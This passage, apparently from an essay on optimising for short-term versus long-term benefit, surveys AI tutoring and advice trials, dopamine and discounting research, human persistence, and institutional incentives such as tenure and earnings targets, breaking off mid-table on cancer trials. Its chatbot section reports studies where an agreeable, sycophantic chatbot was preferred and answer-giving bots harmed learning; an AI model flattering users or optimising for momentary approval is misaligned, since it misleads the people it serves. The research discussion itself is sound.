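Studies of how people use AI can show whether early success goes with later benefit, even though they don't train a model on either. One of the clearest is the randomised trial in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. The students spent four 90-minute sessions on about 15% of the mathematics curriculum. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with one that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI.

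KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students who had no AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without the chatbot. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems than those who had no AI and scored about the same on the test.

Students with the hint-giving chatbot scored highest during practice, followed by those with the ordinary chatbot and then those with no AI. On the test, students with no AI tied for first with the hint-giving group, and those with the ordinary chatbot came last. Students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they were learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, so asking them would not have corrected the practice ranking. The trial shows that a chatbot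 can help with practice while harming learning. It doesn't show that training on practice scores would produce such a chatbot, and a developer who picked the version with the best practice scores would have chosen the hint-giving one, which did not harm learning.

Studies of personal advice show a similar pattern, with smaller effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the one instructed to agree with them. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the agreeable chatbot found their conversations more helpful than users of a neutral one did, but reported less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and satisfaction was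 an exploratory measure, so the harm is far from certain. Still, a developer who chose between the three chatbots by popularity would pick the agreeable one.

Other trials found no lasting benefit and no clear harm. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. About three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, the well-being of those who had discussed these topics was no better than that of people who had chatted with it about hobbies. Following advice is a stronger sign of approval than clicking a thumbs-up button, yet it came with no extra benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI designed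 to build a relationship with its users lifted their mood at first, but the effect faded with repeated use. After a month, there was no discernible gain in emotional or social health.

People may also change their minds about the same answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked eight people to rate 71 of their own conversations with chatbots twice, on average 44 hours apart. Ratings of trust changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it was no longer in force. The study was very small, most of the conversations it recorded were about homework, and ratings that start high have more room to fall than to rise.

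The delays in these studies run from hours to weeks. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive with AI at first while their expertise gradually declined. A year is still short compared with a career, and there is even less evidence about upbringing or whole lives.

### Better early measures

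Developers can look for early measures that correlate more strongly with later benefit. In the selection model, raising the correlation ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the expected benefit from 1,000 candidates, from 0.97 to 1.94 standard deviations. To get the same benefit with the old score, the developer would need more than ten billion candidates.

Averaging several weak scores can also produce a good one. If four scores each have a correlation of 0.3 with the later benefit and are uncorrelated with each other, their average has a correlation of 0.6 with the benefit. The gain is smaller if the scores share a weakness, for instance if flattery raises all four.

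In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several early signals to pursue a goal five months away. They ran a programming course at ten high schools in Taipei and analysed the results of 770 students, all of whom had the same chatbot tutor. Half the students worked through a fixed series of problems. For the other half, an algorithm picked the difficulty of each new problem based on its estimate of how much the student knew and how fast they were learning.

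The algorithm considered whether answers were correct, how many serious attempts the student made, and how good the student's conversations with the tutor were. A language model assessed the last two. Asking the tutor to explain a line of code, for example, suggests more learning than asking for the solution. At the end of the course, the students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI.

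This is better evidence for the reply than a rise in practice scores would be, because the exam came later and the students took it on their own. But the trial compared personalised problems with a fixed series, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the richer signals. It also left the chatbot unchanged, and a final exam result is still easy to measure. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, warns against treating an immediate test, a delayed test and a test on unfamiliar material as interchangeable, since each supports a different claim.

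Asking raters a different question may also help, and it adds no delay. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants compared a model's usual responses with those of a retrained version, some with self-discovery as the goal. The results suggest that current models suit people's immediate preferences but may not suit their preferences about long-term goals such as thinking for themselves. These ratings still record what people expect to be good for them, which may differ from what actually is.

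Developers can also save slow measurements for a shortlist. Suppose a developer takes the ten candidates with the highest early scores out of 1,000, waits to measure their later benefit and keeps the best. With ρ at 0.3, the expected gain is about 2.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 from the early score alone. With ρ at −0.3, using a shortlist turns an expected loss of 0.97 into an expected gain of about 0.7. This method works better for choosing between finished models, which requires only one wait, than for the thousands of updates that produce a model.

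Finding a good early measure, which medical researchers call a surrogate, requires late results to check it against. *Position* (2026) proposes judging advice by delayed outcomes such as regret and progress toward the user's goals, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) suggests turning long-term measurements of users into rewards. According to Denton and colleagues, studies that follow people for months are hard to run on a large scale, and so much else happens in people's lives that researchers can rarely trace a change to one habit of a chatbot. The results also tend to arrive after the developer has finished the model.

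Waiting longer does not by itself produce a better measure. Denton and colleagues point to recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites. Developers first trained these systems to get clicks and likes, then shifted toward long-term value, which they mostly measured by whether people kept using the service. Continued use takes months to observe, but people can keep using a service out of habit or addiction.

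People may also disagree about what the later benefit is. Denton and colleagues note that what users want in the moment may conflict with what is good for them, and that ideas of a good life differ between people and cultures. One parent may hope for a child who is independent at eighteen, while another may want a child who stays close to the family. Somebody has to decide whose hopes count before a developer can look for early signs of a good upbringing.

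## How people stay with careers and child-rearing for years

Most parents spend about twenty years raising a child without a final result to show whether their approach is working. Surgeons and carpenters spend years learning a trade before it pays. This persistence is puzzling because the best-understood part of the brain's reward learning works over seconds.

### Fast learning and steep discounting

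Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to signal to others. In the standard theory, the firing of these neurons tracks a *reward prediction error*, the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. The formula comes from temporal-difference learning, a method of reinforcement learning:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here δ (delta) is the error, r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value estimate for the current situation, V(s′) is the estimate for the next one, and γ is the discount factor. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

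Suppose a tone always comes just before a sip of juice worth 10, and the learner adds a tenth of each prediction error to the tone's value. The tone starts at 0, so the first sip produces an error of 10 and raises the tone's value to 1. The second sip produces an error of 9 and raises it to 1.9. After 22 pairings the tone is worth about 9, and the juice causes little surprise. The surprise now comes at the tone, because nothing predicts the tone. Dopamine neurons behave in much this way, responding in brief bursts to signs that a reward is coming, according to the review *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013).

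Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice learned in about the same total time whether rewards came often or rarely. Mice that heard a tone and got sugar water about once a minute took an average of 94 pairings to start licking at the tone. Mice that did so about once every ten minutes took only 8.8, so both groups needed about an hour and a half. If each pairing corrected a fixed fraction of the error in a mouse's prediction, the first group should have learned faster. If human learning resembles that of these mice, people may learn a great deal from rewards that come rarely. But in both groups the sugar water arrived about a second after the tone, so even the rare rewards were not delayed.

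Burke and colleagues think their result challenges the prediction-error theory. In support of the theory, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) reports that the wiring between dopamine neurons and the cells they act on performs the temporal-difference calculation directly. Neither side proposes a signal that could persist for years until an outcome arrives.

The choices people make between early and late rewards add to the puzzle. These choices usually fit *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward of size A after a delay of D days has a present value of

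V = A / (1 + kD).

The constant k measures impatience and is set to 0.01 per day in the table. For comparison, the last column uses exponential discounting, which has a fixed discount factor, chosen here to give the same value after one year.

| Delay | Value of 100 units, hyperbolic | Value of 100 units, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 76.9 | 88.1 |
| One year | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Five years | 5.2 | 0.05 |
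| Eighteen years | 1.5 | less than a billionth |

The hyperbolic curve drops faster at first and more slowly later, so it gives the distant future far more weight. Even so, a parent with this k would give up one unit of comfort tonight only for a benefit of more than 67 units in eighteen years. k varies a good deal between people, and someone with a k of 0.001 would value the 100 units at 13, so a very patient parent might find the exchange worthwhile. But the discounted payoff can't be the whole explanation, because impatient people raise children too, and few parents weigh a night feed against the child's adulthood before getting out of bed.

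### Learned value and several time scales

Prediction errors can pass value back along a chain of steps. For a trainee, a qualification predicts a job, a good mock exam result predicts the qualification, and an evening of revision predicts a good mock result. Once a good mock result has value, revision can gain value from it long before the trainee gets a job. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes an experiment in which monkeys worked through a task with several steps. Their dopamine responses closely matched the difference between the total reward still to come and what the monkeys had predicted.

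This shortens the wait for feedback but leaves the discount in place. In a chain of ten steps with γ at 0.9, the first step is worth 35% of the final reward, exactly what it would be worth if the learner discounted the reward directly. The learner also has to repeat the chain. With the simple rule above, value moves back one step each time the learner completes the chain, so the first of ten steps gains nothing until the tenth time. Students sit enough exams to learn the value of revision this way, but nobody qualifies as a doctor ten times, and first-time parents have no earlier experience of raising a child to learn from.

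The brain also seems to discount future rewards at several rates at once. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, taught eight mice that each of four smells predicted water after a different delay, from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Some of the 50 dopamine neurons they analysed responded strongly only to the smell with the shortest delay, while in others the response weakened gradually as the delay grew. Exponential discounting fitted the individual neurons better than hyperbolic discounting did, with an average discount factor of 0.56 per second and a standard deviation of 0.21.

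*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) showed in a model that many exponential discounters can together discount hyperbolically. If a neuron's discount rate is λ, a reward after delay D keeps a share e^(−λD) of its value. Averaging this share over an exponential distribution of rates with mean k gives exactly 1/(1 + kD). Neurons with high discount rates account for the steep early drop, and at long delays nearly all the remaining value comes from neurons with low rates.

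A mixture of time scales also lets an animal tell a small reward soon from a large one later. For a neuron with a discount factor of 0.5 per second, one drop of water in one second and eight drops in four seconds both have a value of 0.5. For a neuron with a factor of 0.9, the values are 0.9 and 5.2. An animal with both neurons can rely more on whichever time scale suits the situation.

The time scales in these experiments are tiny compared with a career. Harvard University's account of the study quotes Masset as saying that some neurons "track rewards over much longer periods", but the longest delay the mice faced was 9.4 seconds. At the average discount factor, a reward ten seconds away keeps 0.3% of its value. The neurons' discounting also did not correlate with how early the mice started licking, so the link from these cells to behaviour is incomplete even over seconds. *Dopamine transients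 follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found a similar range of time scales in rats, across parts of the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Such findings help to explain the shape of the discount curve, but an explanation of fifteen years of medical training must also show how a distant result can influence what someone does now.

### Imagination and pride

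People can draw on memories and general knowledge to imagine things they have never experienced, and imagining something years away can produce a feeling about it today. In *Episodic Future Thinking Reduces Reward Delay Discounting*, Peters and Büchel (2010) offered people a choice between money now and more money later. Some trials included a reminder of something the person had planned for around the time of the later payment, such as a holiday. People chose to wait more often when they saw the reminder.

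However, ordinary patience may not require imagining the future. In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012) tested K.C., a man with amnesia who could not imagine future experiences. He still discounted later rewards at a normal rate. Imagining a future also doesn't make the picture accurate, and someone who never opens a textbook can enjoy a daydream about being a surgeon as much as someone who studies.

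Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who studies the brain's reward system, thinks the motive for long-term plans is nearly always a more everyday feeling, the pleasure of doing what friends and idols would admire. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes considers an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in fifteen years and signs up for a chemistry class. The student has never been a doctor, so can't have learned the plan's value from past reward. Byrnes also rejects the idea that the brain uses a discount factor close enough to 1 to span fifteen years. Byrnes argues that the student needs a motive in the present, which this pleasure provides.

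Byrnes calls the proposed brain signal *Approval Reward*. It is strongest when another person is paying attention to you and feels good about you. It then spreads to similar situations, including ones where you are alone and only imagine what that person would think. People experience this as pride. The signal therefore responds to thoughts and plans as well as to events. Someone who saves for three months to buy a car gives up small pleasures, but also feels proud of the plan and tells friends how it is going. In Byrnes's view, the saver's enjoyment of this outweighs the sacrifice from the start.

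The evidence for this mechanism is thin, though many people will recognise the description. Byrnes traces the signal to groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, but calls these groups hypothetical. The theory is also hard to test because imagined approval counts, so almost any solitary persistence can be explained as approval-seeking unless the signal can be measured independently. Byrnes accepts that sociopaths, who in this theory get little or no Approval Reward, can pursue long plans, as can people who are unusually "agentic". Approval therefore can't be the only source of persistence, though it may be the usual one.

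Approval can also encourage the wrong pursuits, since it depends on what a person's friends admire. Byrnes gives the example of *earning to give*, which means taking a highly paid job to donate the money. Most people used to assume that anyone who claimed to be doing this just wanted the salary. Byrnes suggests that the practice became more common once a community formed that admired it. A medical student whose friends admire doctors gets steady encouragement to continue, but would get just as much encouragement to join a band if those friends preferred musicians.

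### Knowledge from other people, and drives from evolution

Friends and relatives may know how things turn out. A grandmother has seen her own and her neighbours' children grow up. When she praises a new parent for being patient with a tantrum, the parent gets, within seconds, a judgment that took the grandmother thirty years to form. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that this helps pass norms on. The parent can follow the norm without knowing which outcomes it is based on.

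But bad advice spreads the same way. For decades in the twentieth century, many experts told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of cot death. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, concluded that evidence of the danger was available by 1970 and estimated that acting on it might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom alone. Parents who followed the advice had their doctor's approval and often a baby who slept more soundly. Cot death is so rare that hardly any family could have noticed the pattern from its own experience, and researchers found it only by comparing many families.

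Parents don't have to learn everything they feel about their children. Adults find a baby's cry unpleasant even if they have never seen what happens to a neglected infant. Evolution can explain this as an *outer loop*, a slower selection process that shapes what the faster learning process rewards. Parents who found crying easy to ignore left fewer surviving children, so their indifference became rarer. That feedback took a generation or more, but the drive it produced acts as soon as a baby cries.

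This outer loop is slow. Suppose a genetic variant makes parents slightly more attentive, so that carriers leave 1% more surviving offspring than other people. In a simple model, the variant needs about 920 generations, or roughly 23,000 years, to spread from 1% of the population to 99%. Over that much time, selection can produce very specific mechanisms. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) destroyed one type of cell in the hypothalamus of mice, and the animals took much worse care of pups. Activating the same cells made male mice groom pups.

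Natural selection can only prepare people for problems that kept recurring. Caring for helpless infants was such a problem for every generation of our ancestors, whereas getting through medical school was not. Selection also favours children who survive and have children of their own, which is a much lower standard than most parents set. People can satisfy a drive without the outcome that shaped it, as when they use contraception to enjoy sex without ever having children.

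### Parenting from day to day

If feelings in the moment keep parents going, studies of daily life should show some sign of those feelings. *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) introduced the *day reconstruction method*, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. Among the 909 employed women in Texas who took part, looking after children ranked near the bottom for positive feelings, below cooking and watching television and only a little above housework.

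White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the Richness of Daily Activities*, asked people how worthwhile each activity seemed as well as how pleasant it was. Time with children scored higher on worth than on pleasure, while watching television scored higher on pleasure. An evening with a child may therefore reward parents that same evening in a way that questions about enjoyment don't measure. This fits Byrnes's account, since people can feel proud while tired and bored.

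The low ratings for enjoyment may not be typical. *In Defense of Parenthood* (Nelson, Kushlev and colleagues, 2013) reports three studies, one of which found that parents felt better while caring for their children than during their other activities. All of this research also relies on what people say about their day. A sense of meaning could result from effort as easily as cause it, since someone who has just spent three hours on a school project has a good reason to decide it was worth doing.

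We also learn little from the ratings about moments when a parent hardly has a choice. A hungry baby cries until somebody feeds it, and feeding brings relief within minutes. Over the first year, thousands of these loops keep the baby alive, whether or not the parent is thinking about the adult it will become. Older children provide fewer such signals. A sullen fifteen-year-old may show little gratitude for months, yet most parents keep paying the bills and worrying about exams.

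### Patience and careers

To study careers, researchers can measure patience early and look at working lives later. In 1966, nearly every school in the Stockholm area asked its 13-year-olds whether they would choose 900 kronor now or 9,000 in five years, in 2012 prices. Waiting would have returned 58% a year, but 13% of the children preferred the money now. Golsteyn, Grönqvist and Lindahl (2013), in *Time preferences and lifetime outcomes*, linked the answers of 11,907 children to official records covering them into their late forties.

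Children who preferred to wait went on to get school grades 0.21 standard deviations higher than the rest, after allowing for their parents' education and income. They were also 5.3 percentage points more likely to complete college. Across the whole group, 19% completed college. Those who preferred to wait had better outcomes in middle age too, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for education.

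| Outcome | Difference for children who preferred to wait | Difference after controlling for education |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings, ages 37 to 48 | about 7% higher | about 1% higher |
| Earnings at 47 | about 6% higher | about 1% higher |
| Days unemployed per year, ages 37 to 48 | 1.7 fewer | 0.5 fewer |
| Death before 50 | 0.9 percentage points less likely | 0.1 percentage points less likely |

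None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. So patience at 13 seems to be associated with a better career mainly because patient children get more schooling. Schools break a long project into lessons, weekly marks and yearly exams. Patient children may do well partly because they are better at getting into and staying in a system that provides short-term rewards.

The study can't show that patience caused any of this. The choice was hypothetical, and something else about the children might explain both their answers and their grades. Golsteyn and colleagues also compared twins to rule out anything that twins share, but with only 117 pairs, the results were too imprecise to show whether patience made a difference. The more patient twin got slightly worse grades on average, with a margin of error wide enough to include the advantage found in the full group. Patience,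 sex, month of birth and the parents' age, education and income together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in school grades and 5% of the variation in long-run earnings.

The more famous evidence comes from the marshmallow test, in which the psychologist Walter Mischel and colleagues let four-year-olds choose between a small treat at once and a larger one if they waited. About ten years later, the children who had waited longest scored highest on achievement tests. But Golsteyn and colleagues point out that the follow-up covered only 95 children. A child alone with a treat also has to resist temptation as well as prefer the larger reward, while a child answering a question about kronor doesn't have to resist temptation.

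In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) repeated the test with a larger and more varied group, focusing on 552 children whose mothers had not completed college. Each extra minute of waiting was associated with achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age 15, around half the size of the original association. Controlling for family background, early ability and the home environment reduced the association by another two-thirds. Most of it came from whether a child could wait at least 20 seconds. Waiting time had almost no association with behaviour at 15.

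Willingness to wait also depends on circumstances. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) gave choices about money to 13,629 people in 61 countries. The same inconsistencies appeared in every country, and people on lower incomes were not significantly more prone to them. But economic inequality and the wider financial environment were associated with differences in how people chose. Taking the money now can be sensible for someone who needs it for rent or doubts that the later payment will come. Averaging over possible risks can produce a hyperbolic curve, just as averaging over many exponential neurons does. If a person doesn't know the daily risk that a promise will fall through, and treats the possible risks as exponentially distributed, the value of the promise declines with the delay D as 1/(1 + kD).

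### Where people fail

The premise that people have their own ways of holding delayed goals may describe an ideal more than ordinary behaviour. Many people drop out of courses, put off saving for old age or return to smoking. Golsteyn and colleagues cite an experiment in which a third of the children chose immediate payment over a return of 150% in two months.

Hyperbolic discounting predicts that people will sincerely plan to wait for a larger reward, then give in as a smaller, earlier one approaches. With k at 0.01 per day, someone offered 40 units now or 100 in a year will take the 40, because the 100 are worth only 21.5 to them today. If both rewards are ten years further away, the same person prefers the 100, which are then worth 2.4, while the 40 are worth 1.1. This preference reverses about five months before the smaller reward arrives. An exponential discounter's preference never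 reverses like this, because the ratio between the two values stays the same.

People also do better at some distant goals than others. Someone who saves too little for old age may still get up every night for a baby, though retirement and the child's adulthood can both be thirty years away. A neglected baby cries, but a neglected pension gives no immediate signal, and friends seldom admire a larger contribution to it. If people had a general ability to act for the distant future, we would expect them to do about equally well at goals with similar delays and importance. Instead, they seem to do better where something rewards or punishes them along the way. For goals that lack such signals, people often set up outside aids such as deadlines and automatic payments.

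### A different kind of motivation, or better short-term rewards?

People may have a kind of motivation that fast reward learning lacks. They can imagine a distant result and act because they want it, even when each step is unpleasant. This would explain why parents persist with ungrateful teenagers and why people write wills that will be read only after their death. Alternatively, people may rely on short feedback loops like any other animal, but with much better internal rewards, which evolution, other people and their own imagination supply.

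The short-loop reading explains more of the evidence. It fits the uneven failures, the parents who find an evening worthwhile without enjoying it, and the way patience at 13 seems to lead to later benefits through school. Researchers have also at least partly identified every mechanism it needs except Approval Reward, which remains a hypothesis.

The strongest evidence that people act for distant results, and not only for present rewards, comes from cases where the two conflict. In 1991, British health authorities began telling parents to put babies to sleep on their backs. Babies tend to sleep less soundly that way, so parents who made the change lost some rest every night to protect against a death that very few of them would ever have seen. Most parents changed anyway, and cot deaths fell by more than half within a few years.

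The campaign probably did change the rewards, as a defender of short loops could argue, because nurses now approved of the new position and parents feared the old one. But parents feared it because they had learned what might happen to the child and already cared whether the child lived. A person who learns that a habit harms a distant goal can start to dislike the habit the same day, without having suffered the harm. Daily persistence seems to depend on early rewards, but people can revise those rewards when they learn something about the distant result. They do this unreliably, and often only after someone else has spent decades collecting the evidence.

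## How institutions protect delayed goals, and how short-term measures distort them

Collecting evidence for decades costs money every year, and the people who begin the work may retire or die before anyone can use the results. Institutions keep such work going by paying people for things they do now, such as examining a patient or teaching a class, and by making it hard to spend the money on something more urgent.

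### The Framingham Heart Study

In the 1940s heart disease killed more Americans than anything else, and doctors knew little about its causes. In 1948 the US Public Health Service began a study of 5,209 adults in Framingham, Massachusetts. Researchers planned to examine them every two years for twenty years and see who developed heart disease.

Everyone involved got some reward before the twenty years were up, though. The participants got free medical examinations, and the researchers got salaries and, from 1957, findings to publish. By 1961 the researchers had linked high blood pressure and high cholesterol to later heart disease and were calling them "factors of risk".

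When the twenty years were nearly up, the government planned to stop funding the study. Thomas Dawber, a former director, raised private money to keep it going, and government funding later resumed. The researchers began to examine the participants' children in 1971 and added a third generation in 2002. The study has lasted this long partly because a few people worked to continue it, though no rule required them to.

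The findings of a slow study that others had started in 1948 let drug companies in the 1980s test heart drugs quickly, by measuring effects such as lower cholesterol instead of deaths. The first statin reached American patients in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol. It took until 1994 for a large trial to show that a statin saved lives. The economist Heidi Williams writes in *What inventions are we missing?* (2019) that the age-adjusted death rate from heart disease in the United States has halved since 1968, largely thanks to statins and two types of drug that lower blood pressure. A fall in smoking also helped. Williams notes that some researchers doubt these drugs would have reached the market if companies had needed to wait for evidence on deaths.

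### What institutions pay now and what they protect

Institutions have several ways of giving people a reason to act now for a result that comes much later.

| Arrangement | What it pays now | What it protects later |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment and charter | A yearly income for staff and students | The capital and the founder's purpose |
| Tenure | A secure salary | Research that may take many years or fail |
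| Delayed vesting | Shares that a manager can't sell yet | The company's value some years ahead |
| Professional norms | Colleagues' respect and a licence to practise | People who can't judge the work themselves |
| Reputation | More customers and better terms | Quality that buyers discover only with time |

An endowment is a fund that an institution invests so that it can spend part of the return each year. In 1264 Walter de Merton gave estates in Surrey to support scholars, and Merton College, Oxford, is still open. If a fund earns 5% a year above inflation and the institution spends 4%, the fund pays for teaching every year while the capital grows by 1% after inflation. A charter limits what later managers can do with the money, so it can also tie them to a purpose that no longer makes sense.

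Tenure makes it very hard for a university to dismiss a professor, even one who publishes nothing for years. Andrew Wiles was a professor at Princeton when he began working on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1986. He worked mostly in secret, announced a proof in 1993 and needed another year to repair it. But a young academic usually has about six years to earn tenure, mainly by publishing. As a result, many academics are free to spend years on one problem only after they have built a record of publishing quickly.

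With delayed vesting, a company gives managers shares that they can't sell for several years. A manager who cuts research to raise this year's profit may lose money when the shares fall later. This protection ends once the manager can sell the shares. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017) that companies' research spending grew more slowly in years when more of the chief executive's shares were about to vest.

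Professional norms work through the approval of colleagues. An engineer who refuses to sign off a weak bridge keeps their respect this week, and people who cross the bridge in forty years are safer. Reputation depends on customers, and it is a weaker safeguard when faults take longer to appear. Suppose a builder makes £20,000 a year and discounts future money at 10% a year, so that all future profits are worth £200,000 today. If bad foundations save £60,000 but ruin the business at once, the builder loses by cheating. If the fault takes fifteen years to show, the lost business is worth only about £48,000 today, and the builder gains.

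### Why weak incentives can be best

Employers can undo these protections by paying too much for early results. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that many employers pay a fixed wage, even when they can measure output well, because most jobs involve several tasks and paying for one draws attention away from the others.

They use the example of teachers. A test can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Suppose an extra hour on tested skills is worth p to the pupils, an hour of other teaching is worth q, and each extra hour on tested skills takes c hours from the rest. The extra hour then has a net value of p − cq. If the test is perfectly accurate, this is also the best bonus to pay per hour's worth of tested results:

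b = p − cq

With p at £20 and c at one half, the best bonus is £20 if the other teaching is worth nothing, £10 if it is worth £20 an hour, and zero if it is worth £40 an hour. Above £40, the formula gives a negative bonus. In practice the best bonus is then zero, because a penalty for good results wouldn't work when teachers could lower their results without effort.

If the test is noisy, a bonus also makes the teacher's income depend on luck. The best bonus becomes

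b = (p − cq) / (1 + rσ²k),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, r measures how much the teacher dislikes risk, and k measures how quickly extra work on the tested skills becomes harder. Noise alone shrinks the bonus but never removes it. A zero bonus comes from the value of the work that the bonus would displace.

The case for a fixed wage is strongest when workers don't mind which tasks they do. A teacher might happily work 40 hours a week without extra pay and divide the time however the school asks. Even a tiny bonus for test results gives this teacher a reason to spend every hour on test preparation. A large bonus might produce 45 hours of work, all of it test preparation. If pupils also need teaching that the test doesn't measure, 20 hours of each is better for them than 45 hours of test preparation alone.

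The argument depends on teachers doing some unmeasured work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom state this assumption explicitly, reasoning that people enjoy work up to a point. If teachers did nothing without a bonus, a fixed wage would produce no teaching.

The unmeasured task can also be maintaining an asset whose value will matter later, such as a machine or a brand. A large bonus for this month's output gives an employee a reason to wear out the machine. Tying pay strongly to output is safer if the worker owns the machine, because the worker then also bears the cost of the damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of almost identical restaurants owned by the chain typically got no performance pay.

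Ownership can't solve the problem for every delayed goal, since nobody can own a pupil's adult life. Another of their remedies is to split the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a salary. Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, similarly warned in a talk reported by MIT Sloan that basing executives' performance pay only on short-term cash flow could put a company's long-term health at risk.

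### Professors and later courses

Students at the US Air Force Academy can't choose their professors in required courses. Carrell and West (2010) used this in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* to compare professors' effects on students' current and later results. Their data covered 10,534 students and 421 teaching staff between 2000 and 2007. Everyone in introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and sat the same exam, which the professors marked together, each taking a different question. The students then had to take more advanced courses in mathematics, science and engineering.

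A professor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus results by about 0.05 standard deviations, and differences between professors had about as large an effect on results in later courses. But different professors did well on each measure. Professors with more than three years' experience scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the rest on current results and 0.66 higher on later ones. Students rated professors higher if they raised current results and lower if they raised later ones. The professor with the worst effect on later courses ranked seventh for current results and sixth for student ratings.

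Carrell and West report a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings, but their underlying estimates imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which could easily be zero. It is therefore safer to conclude that current results were a poor guide to later ones than that raising today's grades does harm. The study also didn't change anyone's pay, so it shows a gap between two measures, while the prediction that pay would widen the gap comes from the multitask model. Carrell and West can only guess at the cause of the gap. Professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have stuck more closely to it.

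Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021), in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, reached a different conclusion at the US Naval Academy, where new students also cannot choose their instructors. They separated scores on common final exams, marked by a committee, from course grades, which instructors set. Instructors who raised exam scores also improved their students' results in the next course. Those who gave easy grades did considerable harm, perhaps because students learned to expect success without much effort. A well-liked instructor who gave easy grades could get excellent student surveys and still leave students badly prepared.

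This suggests that an early measure works better when the person it judges can't control it. Insler and colleagues also cite research by Chetty and colleagues, who followed American schoolchildren into adulthood and found that teachers who raised test scores also raised their pupils' earnings well over a decade later. However, those teachers' pay did not depend on the scores, and the tests might have predicted earnings less well if it had.

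### Managers and earnings targets

Managers of public companies face a very visible early measure, quarterly profit. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. If their company was about to miss an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that reduced the company's value somewhat. To keep earnings smooth, 78% said they would give up some long-term value, though most of these would make only a small sacrifice.

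The executives expected a missed target to hurt the share price and their reputations. Concern for reputation can therefore protect quality in one market and encourage short-term decisions in another, depending on what the people judging can see.

A survey can't show how much value companies lose. Katherine Gunny, in *The Relation Between Earnings Management Using Real Activities Manipulation and Future Performance* (2010), found that companies that seemed to cut spending or adjust sales to narrowly meet a target later performed relatively well. Meeting the target may bring benefits such as investors' trust, or managers may be more willing to make such cuts when they expect good years ahead. The survey is better evidence that managers respond to early measures than that their response usually ruins their companies.

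### Cancer research and the length of trials

A company usually has to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer before selling it, so a trial must run until enough patients have died. That takes less time when the patients are very ill. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private firm paid for the trial for advanced disease, which took 3 years, while the National Cancer Institute, a government body, paid for the trial for early disease, which took 18 years.

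To see whether this was typical, they matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived.

| Patients in the trial | Alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Very few | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer still in one place | About 70% | 6,083 |
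| People without cancer, to prevent it | Not applicable | About 500 |

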